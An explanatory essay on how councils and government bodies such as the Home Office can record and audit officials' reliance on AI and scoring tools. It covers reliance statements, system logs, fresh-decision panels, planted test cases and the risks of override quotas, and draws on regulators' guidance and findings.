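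Indirect effects count too. If the café's score led the tax official to the missing invoice, and the inquiry depended on that invoice, the official should choose "changed the outcome".

The form should ask for two or three sentences of free text, followed by a scale. A scale is quick to complete, and a manager can count the answers across 500 files, but officials can tick a box without thinking, and two people may understand the same level differently. Free text can explain what happened, but it is slow to compare, and officials soon find a safe phrase to repeat. The text should come first because an official who picks the level first may write an explanation to fit it, although nobody appears to have tested which order works better. Having both also lets a reviewer spot contradictions, such as when an official chooses "considered, no effect" but writes "I would otherwise have offered a room".

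### Three statements for one refusal

Suppose the officer found the woman's case finely balanced and the label decided it. The shortest statement the officer could file is this:

> A human reviewed this decision.

A reader can test almost nothing in this sentence. It does not identify the human, and although the reader could confirm from the log that somebody opened the case, the sentence would be true whether the officer relied on the label or ignored it. A notice that AI was used has the same problem.

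The officer might instead write something more impressive:

> I considered all the evidence carefully and reached my own independent decision. The software's rating played no part.

This statement is worse because it is false, but it is easier to test. A reviewer can see from the log whether the officer opened the doctor's letter. The reviewer can also see that the label was on the screen from the start and that the officer recorded no earlier view, so the officer had little basis for claiming that the label played no part. Nobody could prove from the log alone that the label changed the decision.

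An expert witness in a recent English family case, *Cornwall Council v M*, made a similar mistake. Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) recounts that she described her use of AI as merely administrative and said she had checked and corrected everything it produced. In fact she had used it more extensively, and her evidence contained errors and some of the AI's own commentary, including a remark that one version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. Partly for this reason, the court felt unable to place significant weight on her evidence.

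An adequate statement for the housing refusal might read:

> The housing priority tool (version 4.2, threshold 40) showed "31 out of 100, low priority" when I opened the case at 9.12, before I had read anything or formed a view. I then read the application form and the doctor's letter. The tool had the correct answers from the form, but I could not check how it scored the heart condition. The letter supports a higher priority. The form gives no date by which the applicant must leave her friend's home, which would support a refusal even without the rating. I found the case finely balanced, and without the rating I would probably have offered a room. I therefore record the rating's role as "changed the outcome". I signed this statement as the housing officer at 9.19. The housing systems manager is responsible for the tool.

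The council can check the version, score and times against its log, and anyone with the file can look for a date on the form. The woman can check the statement too. If her friend had told her to leave by Friday, she could say so, and that would remove the only reason for the refusal other than the rating. Nobody can check whether the officer would have offered a room, but officers have little motive to invent such an admission.

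The statement is adequate even if the decision was not. A reader might ask why the officer did not phone the woman for the date, or why the council gave its officers a tool without telling them how it handled illness. The statement gives the woman better grounds for an appeal than either of the other two would, and providing such grounds is one reason for having a statement.

The officer who never opened the doctor's letter could also write a truthful statement, by choosing "followed without independent assessment" and naming the unread letter. But an officer who realises before the refusal goes out that they haven't read the letter should read it and decide again. The system could hold back any refusal where the officer chose that level. Officers would then learn to avoid choosing it, so the council would still need the log of which documents they opened.

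### Summaries, searches, queues and drafts

The housing label is easy to record because it looks like a recommendation. Software can also influence a decision earlier, by shaping what the official reads. For example, the football match that never happened reached Birmingham's safety group in a police report, without any recommendation from the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, lists summaries, preliminary assessments, commentary on the law and automated fact-finding among the ways agencies use automated systems.

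The Home Office now uses two tools of this kind in asylum cases. A caseworker decides whether someone has a well-founded fear of persecution, which depends on what the person said at interview and on conditions in the country they fled. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers questions using the department's information about each country. All asylum caseworkers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summaries since April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Both tools write new text, so they can leave out or reword facts that matter to the decision.

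The Home Office told WIRED that its asylum tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information and do not decide claims (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). In its pilot study, *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), none of the 11 caseworkers interviewed after using the AI summaries thought that a summary had influenced their decisions or could do so. Yet in an earlier survey of 26 users, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly. A tool that shapes how a caseworker understands a case can affect the decision without recommending anything, and the caseworker may not notice.

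Suppose a claimant mentions on page 38 of the transcript that the police arrested her cousin, and the summary leaves this out. A caseworker who reads only the summary may find her account thin and refuse the claim. That caseworker could sincerely report that the summary had no effect on the decision.

Nobody outside the Home Office knows how often caseworkers read only the summary. In the pilot, caseworkers who had a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. They may have used the summary in place of the transcript, or they may have read the whole transcript faster, as people do when they already know a document's outline. Some users described the summary as a refresher. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, therefore goes slightly too far in arguing that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces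 the transcript. So do the barristers, who suspect that caseworkers rely on the summaries because they cannot see how the tool could save time if everyone read everything carefully. A statement on each file of whether the caseworker had read the whole transcript, and whether before or after the summary, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The summaries are unreliable enough for this question to matter. The Home Office withdrew 9% of them from the pilot because they were inaccurate or incomplete. After the wider rollout, its specialists checked 203 summaries, and 22% failed the first assessment, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Illingworth found that the specialists score whether a summary has left out the most important facts, but a poor score on this cannot make the summary fail. The share with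 serious omissions could therefore be higher than 22%. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, but it received only seven reports in four months, even though the tool is used in every asylum case. This suggests that caseworkers would report more errors if they answered a question about them on a form for each case.

The barristers saw a legal risk that a caseworker who relies on a summary instead of the transcript will overlook relevant evidence or base the decision on a factual mistake. They did not conclude, on the public evidence, that the tools were making caseworkers' decisions for them. A statement that recorded only whether the caseworker made the final decision would therefore miss the risk they identified. The barristers also argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the tools and show them the summaries. A minister confirmed in August 2026 that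 the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants about the tools. The opinion is advice to a campaigning organisation, not a court ruling, but its argument for showing claimants the summary is strong, because the claimant is the person most likely to notice that her cousin's arrest is missing.

For a summary, the file should contain a copy of the text, a note of whether the official read the original and, if so, whether before or after the summary, and any errors the official found. Finding errors takes work, and although the Home Office requires caseworkers to review the full transcript, *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that it does not require them to verify the output against the source. The pilot summaries also had no references to the transcript. The barristers suggest that an index might be more useful, such as a list of the paragraphs in which a claimant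 describes torture. A caseworker who followed such an index would read the claimant's own words, and the statement could list the paragraphs.

The official should keep the question as well as the answer from a search, because a caseworker who asks about violence against gay men in a particular country may get an accurate reply that omits the risk of prosecution. The statement should also name the country notes that the caseworker opened. The search tool probably gave references, although the barristers assumed that it, like the summaries, did not. Pilot users reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries.

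The version entry would be useful for both tools. WIRED described them as built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Open Rights Group names the later GPT-4o, and Illingworth found no published government document that identifies the model. Without a version entry, a claimant's lawyer who learned of a fault in one of those models could not tell whether it affected the client's case.

An official can say very little about the effect of a queue, because they see only the case that has reached them. The Home Office has software that routes visitor visa applications by likely complexity. An officer who receives an application from the "complex" queue may look harder for problems without receiving any recommendation. The system should record which queue the case came from and whether the official could see this. The official can then say whether they knew which queue it was, but should not have to guess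 what difference it made.

A single tool may combine several of these influences. In June 2026, three English councils were testing a prototype that sorts planning applications, summarises key information and gives the officer an initial assessment, according to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system*. A qualified officer will review and approve every assessment. A record of only that approval would omit the sorting and the summary, which might have influenced the officer's view of the assessment.

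Software may also draft the reasons. According to *СМИ* (2026), a summary by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, the Guardian reported in July 2026 that Britain had refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child in a decision that cited a document invented by AI. An official who asks software to draft "a refusal" has already chosen the outcome and needs only the reasons, while one who asks for "a decision" is also asking for a recommendation. The file should therefore contain the instruction and the first draft, so that a reader can see what the official changed. The official should also record the outcome before asking for the draft.

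### Existing forms in Oregon and England

Some public bodies already ask people to document their use of AI, and a council could borrow from what they have written. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a two-page form for state agencies, has the most similar audience. For each use of AI, an agency must set out what needs review, who may review it and who gives final approval. Before releasing the output, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". The agency keeps a log of individual reviews only if it thinks one appropriate, and in many cases ordinary steps such as signing a document or closing a ticket are enough.

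That arrangement makes sense for the low-risk internal work in Oregon's example, where a reviewer checks names, dates and amounts. The state requires more detail for higher-risk uses, but the form has no entry for how much an output counted in a decision. If a housing officer's signature on a refusal were the only evidence of review, it would be no more informative than "a human reviewed this decision". Accepting blame for a mistake also doesn't explain how it happened. An officer could sincerely accept responsibility for refusing the woman without mentioning the label.

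The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals and examines major infrastructure projects in England, asks for more detail in guidance it updated on 23 September 2026 (Haycock, 2026, *AI In Planning Casework*). Anyone who submits evidence prepared with AI must explain what they used it for and how, identify the paragraphs, sections or images concerned, confirm what checks they made and accept responsibility for accuracy. If several experts contributed to a document, each one who used AI should make a separate declaration. A council or applicant that uses AI to summarise the public's comments must still provide the originals.

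All of these would improve a reliance statement, especially the rule on originals, which would let a reader check an asylum summary against the transcript. The Inspectorate's 2024 guidance asked parties to name the software they used, but the current version does not. The Inspectorate can examine a party's evidence on its merits whichever tool produced it, but a council that uses the same software for thousands of decisions needs the name and version to find the other people affected by a fault.

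In its final report in October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, proposed that ordinary witnesses should have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Experts could use AI in that way but would have to declare it and give the court and the other side enough information to test the evidence. They would name the tool only if its name was needed for that purpose. The committee that writes the court rules has yet to adopt these recommendations.

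The expert's declaration is the better model for an official, who may lawfully rely on software as long as others can examine how. The Council's definition of influence is also useful. AI influences content if it affects the "selection, analysis, development or evaluation" of that content without producing it, which is what a summary of an asylum interview may do. The law firm Lewis Silkin warns that the definition might also cover harmless uses, such as putting raw evidence in chronological order, and that people may disagree about whether a particular use influenced anything. A form can reduce such disagreements by having officials record first what the software did and then what difference it made.

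The Inspectorate's guidance and the Council's proposals apply to people who submit material, not to the inspectors and judges who decide. Haycock notes that the Inspectorate's guidance does not legally bind even the parties. Decision-makers have mostly published general policies. The Scottish Government's planning appeals division has a statement on how it may use AI in casework (Scottish Government, *Planning and Environmental Appeals*). According to Lancefield's *New Judicial Review Guidance Explained* (2026), the judiciary of England and Wales recently issued one on how judges use AI. People can learn from a general policy which uses are possible, but not what happened in their own case.

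Highland Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains that the council wants planning applicants to declare their use of AI because its case officers need to understand where the material they assess came from and how it was handled. An applicant has much the same reason to ask how a case officer handled the application.

### The file, the letter and minor uses

The full statement belongs on the file, where appeal panels, auditors and the council's lawyers can use it. It should rarely be longer than the adequate example above. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information can obscure a decision as much as too little, and that an account should suit its reader. For example, if an officer pasted in the software's technical manual, readers could easily miss the sentence about the doctor's letter.

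The woman needs something shorter in her refusal letter:

> We use software that compares your answers with those of past applicants. It rated your application low priority, with a score of 31 out of 100. An officer read your form and your doctor's letter and thought the decision was close. The rating led the officer to refuse your application. You did not tell us when you must leave your friend's home. If you have a date, please send it to us. You can also ask for the full record of how we used the rating.

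This keeps the output, the evidence the officer read and the role of the rating, and it tells her what she could usefully send. It leaves out the version number and the times, which she can get from the full record. The council's lawyers might prefer "the rating was one factor we considered", but then the letter would make the rating seem less important than the file does, and she might discover the difference during her appeal.

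Some uses of software are too minor for either version. Highland Council does not ask applicants to declare spellchecking, grammar suggestions, formatting or accessibility tools. Mid Devon District Council's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions* asks for a declaration where AI has had a "material role". A public body could apply a similar test to itself and require a statement whenever software might have affected what the official knew, thought or wrote about the merits of the case. An officer who spellchecks a refusal letter would not have to record it.

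Transcription is harder to classify. The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), groups it with spellchecking as something that needs no declaration. That is reasonable for a witness, who can read and correct the statement before signing it. But if the woman had described her symptoms by telephone and the software had turned "I can't manage stairs" into "I can manage stairs", she might never have seen the mistake. The council handling her application could leave transcription out of the reliance statement if it sends applicants the transcript to correct. Otherwise the officer should record that software transcribed the call and whether anybody checked the transcript against the recording.

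## Checking the statements against what officials did

Suppose an officer refuses an application that the software labelled "low priority", and records the label's role as "considered, no effect". To test that claim, a reviewer would have to know what the officer would have decided without the label, which nobody can observe. A reviewer may spot a contradiction, such as a doctor's letter that the officer claims to have read but never opened, but most doubtful statements contain nothing so obvious.

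A council can test thousands of statements together more easily than it can test one. If the label made no difference in any of the cases, officers who see it should agree with it about as often as officers who don't. The council can measure both rates, and if they are far apart, some of the statements must be wrong, though the council cannot tell which.

Auditors have to look for that evidence outside the reliance statements. In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, Hopkins, who works in the UK public sector, describes a case in which AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, though she had neither made nor certified them. The opposing lawyers found out by getting an independent transcript, which differed in 39 places, and by contacting the transcriber. For reliance statements, the first place to look is the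 system log, because it takes the least work to check.

### Logs, stock phrases and differences between officers

The log can show whether the officer opened each document named in the statement, for how long, and whether the label was already on the screen. A single mismatch is only a reason to ask the officer, who may have read a paper copy, but a pattern of mismatches is harder to explain. If a six-page medical report stays open for a median of five seconds across 300 refusals, officers are not reading it.

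The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, suggests checking a set share of logs, such as 10%, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes (EDPS, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, 2026). Both matter because officers may read promising applications closely and only glance at the rest. The percentage matters less than the number of cases. Checking 10% of 10,000 decisions gives a sample of 1,000, which is plenty, but checking 10% of 200 gives only 20. A sample of 20 would miss a fault affecting one case in 20 about a third of the time.

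The auditor should also compare the letter the official approved with the one the applicant received. Hopkins reports that a Florida lawyer told an appeal court he had found and removed invented authorities from an AI draft, but the court had received the uncorrected version.

Next, the auditor can search for repeated wording. Repetition alone proves little, because an officer who honestly describes forty similar applications will write similar sentences. A sentence that does not fit the case is more telling, such as "the medical evidence did not change my view" in a file with no medical evidence. Varied wording does not prove that the officer thought about each case, because a chatbot can reword the statement each time.

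Officers' rates of agreement with the recommendations are worth comparing only if the officers get similar cases, ideally because the system allocates them at random. If one officer agrees 99.9% of the time and a colleague 93%, the first may be deferring to the system or the second may be careless. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, therefore treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft. A low override count can also be due to chance. If officers override 0.6% of recommendations overall, more than half of those with 100 cases each would have no overrides. The comparison is most useful for choosing which officers' cases somebody should decide again.

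### Deciding a sample afresh

For a fresh decision, a panel of experienced officers decides closed cases again from the original papers, without seeing the label, the first decision or the statement. Someone first has to remove any trace of the label, including remarks in the officer's notes. The panel must also ignore evidence that arrived later, or it will blame the officer for not knowing it.

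Two panel members should decide each case separately. If they disagree in 6% of cases, a tool that disagrees with the panel in 8% may be little worse than another experienced officer, and some of the disagreements counted as errors will be matters of judgement.

The panel provides a standard for judging outcomes, but it does not show what ordinary officers would have done without the software. To learn that, the council needs ordinary officers to decide a random sample of cases with the label hidden. The EDPS and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens both suggest having staff regularly make decisions without the tool. Live cases would show how officers behave under normal pressure, but if the software is better than the officers, the applicants in the sample would get worse decisions, a risk that using closed cases avoids.

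A panel's time is limited, so the council may want to focus it on certain cases. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a way to choose which AI decisions to audit, using a score for how reliable each one seems. The method aims to keep the share of undetected errors below a chosen limit with as few audits as possible. A council could likewise send more of the doubtful recommendations to its panel. It should still include some recommendations at random, because software can be wrong about heart conditions even when it reports high confidence, and those errors would go unnoticed if nobody audited the cases.

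That method assumes that an audited decision is always correct. On the same assumption, a council whose officers review every recommendation would have no errors in its decisions.

### An invented audit of 10,000 decisions

In this invented example, a council's officers decide 10,000 housing applications with the software's recommendation on screen, and they write in every reliance statement that they reviewed the case independently. A panel then decides all 10,000 cases afresh and finds that the software was wrong in 800. The officers had overridden it in 60 cases and were right to do so in 45 of them.

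| | Officer followed the tool | Officer overrode the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 9,185 | 15 |
| Tool wrong | 755 | 45 |

The officers caught 45 of the tool's 800 errors, or 5.6%. They also replaced 15 correct recommendations with wrong decisions, so their review reduced wrong decisions only from 800 to 770. If each review took seven minutes, the officers spent about 39 hours for each wrong decision avoided. Review was a very weak safeguard, but these figures aren't enough to establish whether the officers didn't check the recommendations or checked them and couldn't tell which were wrong.

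Three-quarters of the 60 overrides were right, whereas the tool would have been wrong in only about five of 60 cases picked at random. The officers could therefore recognise some of the tool's errors, though perhaps only obvious ones.

The officers agreed with the tool in 99.4% of cases. That figure alone would not show deference, but the panel's result makes it suspicious, because officers who made no mistakes would have agreed only 92% of the time. The council then asked officers to decide a random sample of 500 cases without seeing the tool's output, and their decisions matched it in 90%. Sampling error could shift that figure by about three percentage points, far too little to explain the gap between 90% and 99.4%.

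At the unaided rate, officers would have departed from the tool in about 1,000 of 10,000 cases, but they did so in 60. The output therefore seems to have changed about 940 decisions and removed 94% of the disagreement, compared with under a fifth for the bail judge in Wisconsin.

The output may not have made those decisions worse, because some of the unaided officers' disagreements with it would have been their own mistakes. If each decision is either to offer or to refuse a room, officers who agree 90% of the time with a tool that is wrong in 8% of cases could themselves be wrong in anywhere from 2% to 18% of cases. To find out whether its officers do better alone, the council would need the panel to mark the unaided decisions too.

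If "independent" means that the output made no difference, roughly 940 of the 10,000 statements are probably untrue. If it means only that the officer read the file before agreeing, all of them could be true, and the council would have to check the log to find out. The figures don't show which officers wrote false statements, and many of those who did may have believed what they wrote.

Few councils could decide 10,000 cases twice, but a panel could examine all 60 overrides and a random 1,000 of the cases where the officer agreed with the tool. It would find about 76 errors among those 1,000. The council could then estimate that officers caught between 5% and 7% of the tool's mistakes, which is precise enough to act on.

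### Test cases with a known error

The remaining check is to give officers cases where the auditor knows the recommendation is wrong. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this mystery shopping. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, describes a design that a council could adapt. The tester settles the right answer independently, keeps a verified original and introduces one known error into a copy. For the housing tool, the auditor might prepare an application that plainly deserves a room, label one copy "low priority" and another correctly, and give the two copies to different officers. If officers reject both labels equally often, they are not detecting the error.

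Suppose the council plants 200 wrong recommendations and officers catch 30, or 15%, with a margin of error of about five points. That margin assumes the 200 results are independent. If 20 officers each had ten test cases and two careful officers made most of the catches, the result for a different group of officers could differ by much more than five points.

Officers caught about 15% of the planted errors, compared with 5.6% of the errors in the live cases, but the two figures measure different things. The planted errors may have been easier to see, or officers may have guessed that they were being tested. The panel may also have counted close judgements among the tool's 800 errors. The test shows that officers missed about 85% of errors that the auditor had designed to be detectable, but it cannot show how many errors of other kinds they miss.

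*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on human oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks or theory. A council's test can have the same weakness if officers take it in a quiet training room. Hopkins wants to know whether reviewers catch realistic failures under their normal working conditions, so the test cases should arrive in the usual queue, with the usual targets.

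A test case in a live queue could become a real decision. If the software treats an invented applicant as genuine, it may reserve a room that a real family needs. If the auditor puts a wrong label on a real application and the officer follows it, the council has deliberately put somebody at risk of sleeping on the street. A correction might come too late, so the auditor should never alter the recommendation on an open application.

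Test cases should use invented people, with a hidden marker that stops the system from sending a letter, allocating a room or passing data to another department. The marker should also keep the cases out of the council's statistics and any data used to retrain the model. An officer who rightly phones the doctor listed in a test case should reach somebody on the audit team.

Even harmless tests take time away from real applicants. At 40 applications a day, 200 test cases take five working days, so the council should reduce officers' targets to match. The EDPS accepts planted anomalies only if they don't affect individuals or harm the operators' performance.

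### Fairness to the people in the files

Officers should know in advance that the council runs tests, what it records and what it does with the results, though not which cases are tests. Otherwise monitoring can make them defer more to the automated recommendation. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites a study of Polish job centres whose handbook stated that the system recorded any change staff made to its data. A trainer warned staff that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. Staff seldom went against the algorithm. A council that investigates only overrides would likewise discourage officers from making them.

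Test results are also weak evidence against an individual officer, because one who misses nine test cases out of ten may have had an unusually hard batch or a bad week. The EDPS wants failures to lead to a review of the whole system instead of scapegoating, which is a suitable response to an office-wide result like 15%. This should not protect an officer who repeatedly claims to have read documents that the log shows nobody opened, but the officer should see the log and have a chance to explain before the council acts.

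Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording decision-making in vast detail raises privacy and surveillance concerns. A panel that rereads an applicant's medical letters intrudes further on the applicant's privacy. This is easier to justify if the applicant can benefit from it, so the council should correct any wrong refusal the panel finds.

### What regulators have found and ask for

The clearest British evidence that organisations misdescribe human review comes from recruitment. *Recruitment rewired*, published by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in March 2026, draws on evidence gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and chose manually whom to take forward. But the ICO found that in practice employers were using the tools to make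 solely automated decisions.

The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates, partly because there were so many applicants. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everybody, but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button and other candidates in the same round got a proper review.

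The findings came from private-sector employers who took part voluntarily, and the ICO describes the work as neither an audit nor an investigation, so they cannot show how common the problem is in councils. Recruiters also have a reason to ignore the bottom of the list because they need to fill only a few posts, whereas a housing officer has to decide whether each applicant qualifies. But the same legal test applies to councils, and a "low priority" label in a long queue can lead officials to ignore cases just as a red one can. Police and other law enforcement bodies face a similar test, in which only adverse effects count, under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the Data Protection Act that Parliament has since amended.

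Other organisations' assurances deserve similar caution. Government research cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) found that 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The employers in the recruitment work had also believed their managers were checking.

The Dutch tax authority had more than 100 tools for selecting tax returns and taxpayers for attention. It told the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that people were involved in the process for more than three-quarters of them. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the regulator did not accept this as sufficient and told the authority to assess whether the involvement was meaningful, adapt its processes where necessary, and examine whether some uses needed new legislation. The regulator had not itself found that the involvement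 was meaningless.

The audit criteria in the ICO's *Human review* cover much of the evidence in the invented example. The ICO expects organisations to document their sampling method and sample size, set target accuracy rates and tolerances, and report the results to senior managers. Reviewers should have a manageable caseload, suitable training and enough independence to influence senior decisions. Organisations should log overrides with reasons, as well as what reviewers considered before making their final decisions. The second log is essential because a log of overrides alone would cover only 60 of the 10,000 cases in the example. The criteria also list mystery shopping as an option.

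The criteria do not specify what share of errors reviewers should catch. Each organisation sets its own tolerance, so a council should choose one before it sees the results. Otherwise it may decide afterwards that 5.6% was acceptable.

### After a bad result

The first consequence may be legal. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may effectively be solely automated. A 99.4% agreement rate would count as routine agreement, and the logs would help determine whether reviewers can demonstrate genuine assessment.

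If the council cannot show that officials made a genuine assessment, it should stop describing the decisions as human ones. It would then have to give applicants the safeguards in Article 22C, including human intervention on request. This could be an improvement, because seven minutes on each of 10,000 files adds up to about 1,167 hours, enough to give more than 1,100 people who ask a proper hour-long review. But people in a housing crisis may not know to ask. The housing tool also uses health information, so the council may have no lawful basis for automating the decision at all. In that case, it must restore real human involvement or stop using the tool.

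Before changing the workload, the council should find out whether more time would help. It could repeat the test, giving one group of officers 20 minutes per file and telling another group to look for a wrong recommendation. *Known Good, Known Bad* similarly compares neutral conditions with an explicit request to audit. If either group catches most of the errors, officers can find them but currently have too little time or reason to look. Lower targets or a different screen might then be enough. If both groups miss most of the errors, the files probably do not contain what officers need, and more time would not help.

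In that case the council should consider withdrawing the tool. The fact that a person checks it would no longer be a good reason to keep it. The ICO advises suspending a system, if necessary, when serious or frequent mistakes are found, and suggests having a manual process ready. The council should also compare the tool with what would replace it, since unaided officers might have a higher error rate than the software's 8%.

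Withdrawing the tool does not help people it has already harmed. If the panel examined only a sample, it found about 76 wrong decisions where officers had followed the tool, and nearly 700 more remain in the other files. The council should look for what the known errors have in common, such as a heart condition or a particular software version, and reopen every matching refusal. If there is no pattern, it may have to write to everyone it refused and offer a new decision. But taking a room back from someone who received it by mistake could do more harm than the error did.

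A council that does none of this also takes a legal risk. Shoosmiths says that breaches of the UK GDPR can lead to complaints, fines and compensation for damage. When an Austrian court considered whether decisions were solely automated, it gave weight to training staff to make independent assessments, routinely scrutinising results, keeping records and discussing outcomes with the people affected. A council could have policies covering all of these and still catch only one error in 18, so it should be ready to show a court its test results as well.

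### Overrides made to meet a target

The EDPS lists override frequency and error detection rate among the measures an organisation might track. Tracking them is sensible, but setting a target for either can make decisions worse, for example if a manager demands more overrides after such an audit.

Suppose the council in the example requires officers to override 5% of recommendations, or 500 in 10,000. They make the 60 overrides they would have made anyway and choose the other 440 at random. About 33 of those correct an error, and 407 replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. Wrong decisions increase from 770 to about 1,144. But the share of the tool's errors that officers catch also rises, from 5.6% to almost 10%, so a manager looking at that figure would think the policy had worked.

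The panel could detect random overriding by checking how many overrides were right, a share that would fall from 75% to about 16%. Test cases with correct recommendations would also reveal it, because officers overriding at random would reject these as often as wrong ones. A council should therefore always report both the errors officers catch and the correct recommendations they reject. It should not set a quota for overrides, because an officer who is short of the quota may refuse people whom the software rightly put first.
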